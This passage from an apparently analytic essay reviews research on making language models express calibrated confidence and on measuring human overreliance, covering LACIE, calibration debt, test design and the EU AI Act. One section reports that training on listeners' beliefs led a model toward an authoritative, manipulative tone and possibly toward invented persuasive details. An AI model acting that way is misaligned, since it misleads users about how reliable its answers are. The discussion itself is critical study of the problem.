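Suppose the model's evidence makes one book 60% likely to be the right answer and another 40%. A paragraph that leaves the reader at 60% and 40% gets an average reward of −0.67. One that leaves the reader 95% sure of the first book averages −1.23, because the reward is very low when the second book is right. The logarithmic reward does not favor absurd answers here, because it depends on the reader's belief in the truth, not on confidence in whatever the model wrote.

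Band and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, to express doubt. They sampled eight paragraphs from it for each request and had another model, Claude 2, merge the eight into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight named the same book, the summary might give that book a confidence of 75%. They trained Llama on these summaries before applying the reward. Paying people to read every paragraph would have cost too much, so two other models simulated the reader, one listing the possible answers and the other assigning probabilities to them.

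In a test with crowdworkers, the reader's calibration error was 40 points for a version of Llama trained only for accuracy and 12 points for the linguistically calibrated one. Accuracy was about 60% for both. Most of the improvement came from training on the merged summaries, which reduced the error to 16 points before training with the reader-based reward began.

The test shows that people can read the model's confidence statements correctly, but not that the statements change what people believe. Band and colleagues gave the crowdworkers the correct answer along with each paragraph, and asked them to report which answer the text favoured and how strongly, taking the text literally and ignoring what they already knew. For paragraphs without hedges they nearly always reported 100%, so the error of 40 points is the share of questions that the model got wrong. A real reader would probably doubt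 some of those paragraphs, which would make the improvement smaller. On the other hand, a reader who defers to the model might ignore the hedges that these workers were told to take literally.

The method also works less well away from trivia. On biomedical questions, with Claude playing the reader, the calibration error was 34 points, compared with 62 for the model trained for accuracy. In biographies, another kind of text it had not trained on, the calibrated model made a higher share of correct claims, but Band and colleagues think this is partly because it made vaguer ones. It was unsure whether the racing-car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, for instance, but certain that he had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. (He is South African.)

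### Training against a listener who can reject the answer

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simpler reader, who just accepts or rejects each answer. They had Mistral-7B, another small model, write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and state its confidence in words. A second copy of the model played the listener. The researchers told it to ignore its own knowledge and blanked out the answer itself, so that it had to judge mainly by how sure the text sounded. They then ranked the outcomes:

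> right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right but rejected > wrong but accepted

The training data consisted of pairs of answers to the same question, one with a better outcome than the other. The ranking of outcomes reflects a judgment that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit every use.

They then tested the model on five people playing a trivia game in which the answers supposedly came from a teammate. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the players already knew. The paper reports counts from which the error acceptance rate can be calculated.

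| | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

Users accepted far fewer errors and almost as much good advice, which is the result designers of warnings hope for. The model was right about as often as before, so the improvement came from how it presented its answers and from declining to answer some questions. In the automated test, the trained model declined to answer 25% of the questions, compared with less than 1% before training. At that rate, about 20 of the 78 replies in the human test would have contained no answer to accept, which could account for the whole drop of 15 accepted errors. If so, LACIE mostly achieved what Kalai and colleagues want from better scoring, but by a different method.

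The test is small and does not address perceived authority. Calling the source a teammate presumably made it seem like an equal, so nobody knows whether people who think a chatbot is wiser than they are would pay the same attention to its doubts. Researchers could include authority in the training by telling the simulated listener that the speaker is an expert, then check whether real users who see the chatbot as an expert respond the same way.

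The closest later work focuses again on the model rather than on what users believe. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the wording of an answer after a model has written it, so that the hedges match a separate estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The method works only as well as that estimate, and the best estimate the researchers tried requires the model to answer the same question several times. They leave adapting the wording to particular audiences for future research.

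### Making overreliance a standard measurement

Developers could also require that overreliance be measured, whatever the training method. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it should become a central measurement in research on language models and in decisions to release them. They admit that evidence of harm from ordinary use is thin and consists largely of isolated cases, but they attribute this partly to a lack of good measures. They had three language models label 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025, and incidents involving overreliance made up a sustained share.

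Existing measures suit tools that give one recommendation at a time. Researchers count how often people agree with the advice, how often they switch to it, or how far they move a numerical estimate towards it. A long conversation with a chatbot may contain no distinct recommendation to accept or reject. A user might accept an argument but reject its conclusion, or adopt the chatbot's framing of a problem in the second message without noticing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing people's drafts before and after they see the model's text, tracking the model's influence from message to message, and recording how often people check sources. For fluent, persuasive answers, they propose planting errors in controlled studies and plotting how often people rely on the answers against how often the answers are right.

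Their suggestion for open-ended questions seems less sound. They would call it overreliance when someone relies on the model and doesn't get the outcome they wanted. But outcomes depend partly on luck. A patient who follows a correct recommendation and suffers a rare side effect has not relied on the model too much, while one who takes its advice to mix warfarin with ibuprofen has, even if they happen not to bleed. Luck would average out over thousands of users, but the difficulty of their problems would not, so a model that people consult about hopeless situations would appear to cause overreliance.

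Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, want organisations to keep measuring after they adopt a system. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. People trust a system more with every use if it is right most of the time, and its serious failures may be too rare to correct that trust, so the gap may go unnoticed until it matters.

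To track the debt, they would audit a sample of decisions and take a weighted count of those in which actual reliance exceeded justified reliance. They would also record how often staff accept wrong recommendations, and occasionally slip blind test cases into the work. If hospital pharmacists accept a chatbot's answer about drug interactions without looking it up 95% of the time, and an audit finds that this was justified 80% of the time, the debt on that task is 15 points.

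The paper offers no data, and its curve of rising debt is only an illustration. The measure also counts too much reliance on a system but not too little. If the same pharmacists ignored the chatbot on a task where it was nearly always right, their debt there would be zero. A manager could therefore reduce the debt to zero by frightening staff away from the system. The measure's great advantage is that an organisation can use it on real work, because quizzes and laboratory tasks can't show what people do at the end of a long shift.

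### What an adequate test would need

A test of whether authority and confidence multiply harm needs a fixed set of answers, some right and some with known errors. Researchers can include far more errors than a real model makes, provided they report separately how often participants accept right and wrong answers, then reweight the results to the model's real error rate. This works only if participants get no feedback during the test, or they would learn from the unusual number of mistakes. Including errors that models made without being told to would also help, since planted errors may be easier or harder to spot.

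The same answers would then appear in both hedged and confident wording, with source labels or track records that make the source seem more or less authoritative. Participants would rate the source before seeing any test answers, to show whether the labels changed their opinion of it. Another group would answer without AI. The results should count right answers that participants rejected as well as wrong answers they accepted.

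Such a test would have to be large. Suppose people accept 20% of hedged errors and 30% of confident errors from a source of low standing, and 40% and 60% from a source of high standing. If each person judges one wrong answer, the test would need about 75 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of confidence, which is 15 points. To have the same chance of detecting the interaction, which is the 10-point difference between confidence's effects for the two sources, it would need about 670 people per group. Having each person judge several answers would reduce these numbers, but not in proportion, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

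Developers could run a smaller version of the test before each release, using the model's usual wording and only two levels of authority. They should be wary of reporting a single average, which can change even if the model stays the same. If 20% of sceptics and 60% of admirers believe a model's errors, the average is 40% when the two groups are the same size, but it rises as more users come to admire the model.

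### Arguments against targeting users' beliefs

A text that is calibrated for one reader can mislead another. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time when it writes "probably". One reader takes the word to mean 75%, and another, who thinks the model knows best, takes it to mean 95%. A weaker phrase might bring the second reader down to 75% but would lower the first to 50%. The Japanese and English readers studied by Rathi and colleagues differed in much this way. Band and colleagues allow for such differences by always referring to a particular reader in their definition.

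Numbers reduce the problem, because "75%" leaves less room for interpretation than "probably". Readers may also adapt. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people worked with AI confidence signals that were calibrated in four ways, and became more accurate and better calibrated within 50 trials. They seem to have adjusted both their general trust and the weight they gave to the signals, learning most from the most informative errors. This supports fixing only the model and keeping its signals consistent, since readers can't learn what a signal means if its meaning changes with every user. But the argument applies only where people find out which answers were wrong.

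The case for belief-based training is weaker where it relies on simulated readers. In Band and colleagues' test, the correlation between people's and Claude's readings of the calibrated model's confidence was 0.63, compared with 0.89 between one person and another. The 0.63 may overstate Claude's agreement with people, because the researchers had removed five workers whose judgments matched Claude's too rarely. LACIE's simulated listener also predicted people poorly. It accepted 76% of the model's right answers before training and only 55% after, but human participants showed hardly any such drop. That mistake happened to be harmless, but a model could as easily learn phrases that sound doubtful to another model and reassuring to a person. Regular checks with human readers would catch this but add expense.

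A more serious worry is manipulation, because training on users' beliefs favours anything that changes them, not only hedges. After LACIE training, the model added more detail and took a more authoritative tone when it was right. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it said it was 100% confident and gave its reason as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The training checked only whether the final answer was correct, so it could also have rewarded an invented detail that made a correct answer more convincing. When the model is confidently wrong, the same authoritative tone would make the error more persuasive.

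Supporters can reply that these rewards are tied to the truth, unlike rewards based on users' approval. Users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Supporters can also argue that every choice of wording has some effect on what people believe, even when a model isn't trained on their beliefs, so it may be better to choose that effect deliberately. This reply is convincing for factual questions with known answers, but it fails for questions such as whether to leave a husband, where the developer would have to decide what the user ought to believe.

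One safeguard would be to require every statement to match the model's confidence, and to use readers' beliefs only to choose between accurate statements. A model with 75% confidence could then write "75%", "three times in four" or "probably, but check", whichever people understand best, but could not write "89%" to overcome readers' stubbornness. This would rule out the deliberately inflated displays that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested and, unless a teacher disclosed them, the overcautious probabilities that novices learned most from in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*. The paper treats this conflict as an alignment problem because the signal that best describes a model may not be the one that helps the reader most.

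Finally, deferring to a model becomes more reasonable as the model improves. If a model is right 99% of the time and its user 80% of the time, a user who accepts every answer gets 10 wrong in 1,000 questions. A more careful user who catches half of the model's errors but also rejects 5% of its right answers gets about 16 wrong. A developer who trained the model to lower the error acceptance rate could therefore easily make its users worse off.

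Ibrahim and colleagues reply that measurement becomes more important as models improve, because the remaining errors are harder to detect and people must still oversee these systems for legal and social reasons. Both points can be true. For everyday questions, the right comparison is how many errors users make with and without the model, and by that standard near-total deference to an excellent model is fine. But the error acceptance rate is the right measure for someone whose job is to catch the model's errors, because they add nothing by deferring to it.

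### What companies and the law already ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give the rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does. They rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. LACIE's ranking has the same worst case but judges it by what the listener does. The Model Spec also tells models to help users reach their own conclusions and not to steer them towards the model's own agenda.

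Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has and to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It also says that people's trust in AI should respond to whether that trust is warranted, which comes close to asking for user calibration. But the constitution describes how Claude should behave, and doesn't set a limit on how many of the model's errors its users may accept.

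Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The article covers high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to supply each system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware of this tendency in themselves. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

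Awareness is a low standard, because people can know that an AI makes errors and still follow its wrong advice, as many of Vicente and Matute's participants did. Article 14 does not require a provider to show how often overseers catch mistakes, although a test with planted errors could measure this. The article would also usually not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about warfarin and ibuprofen. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.
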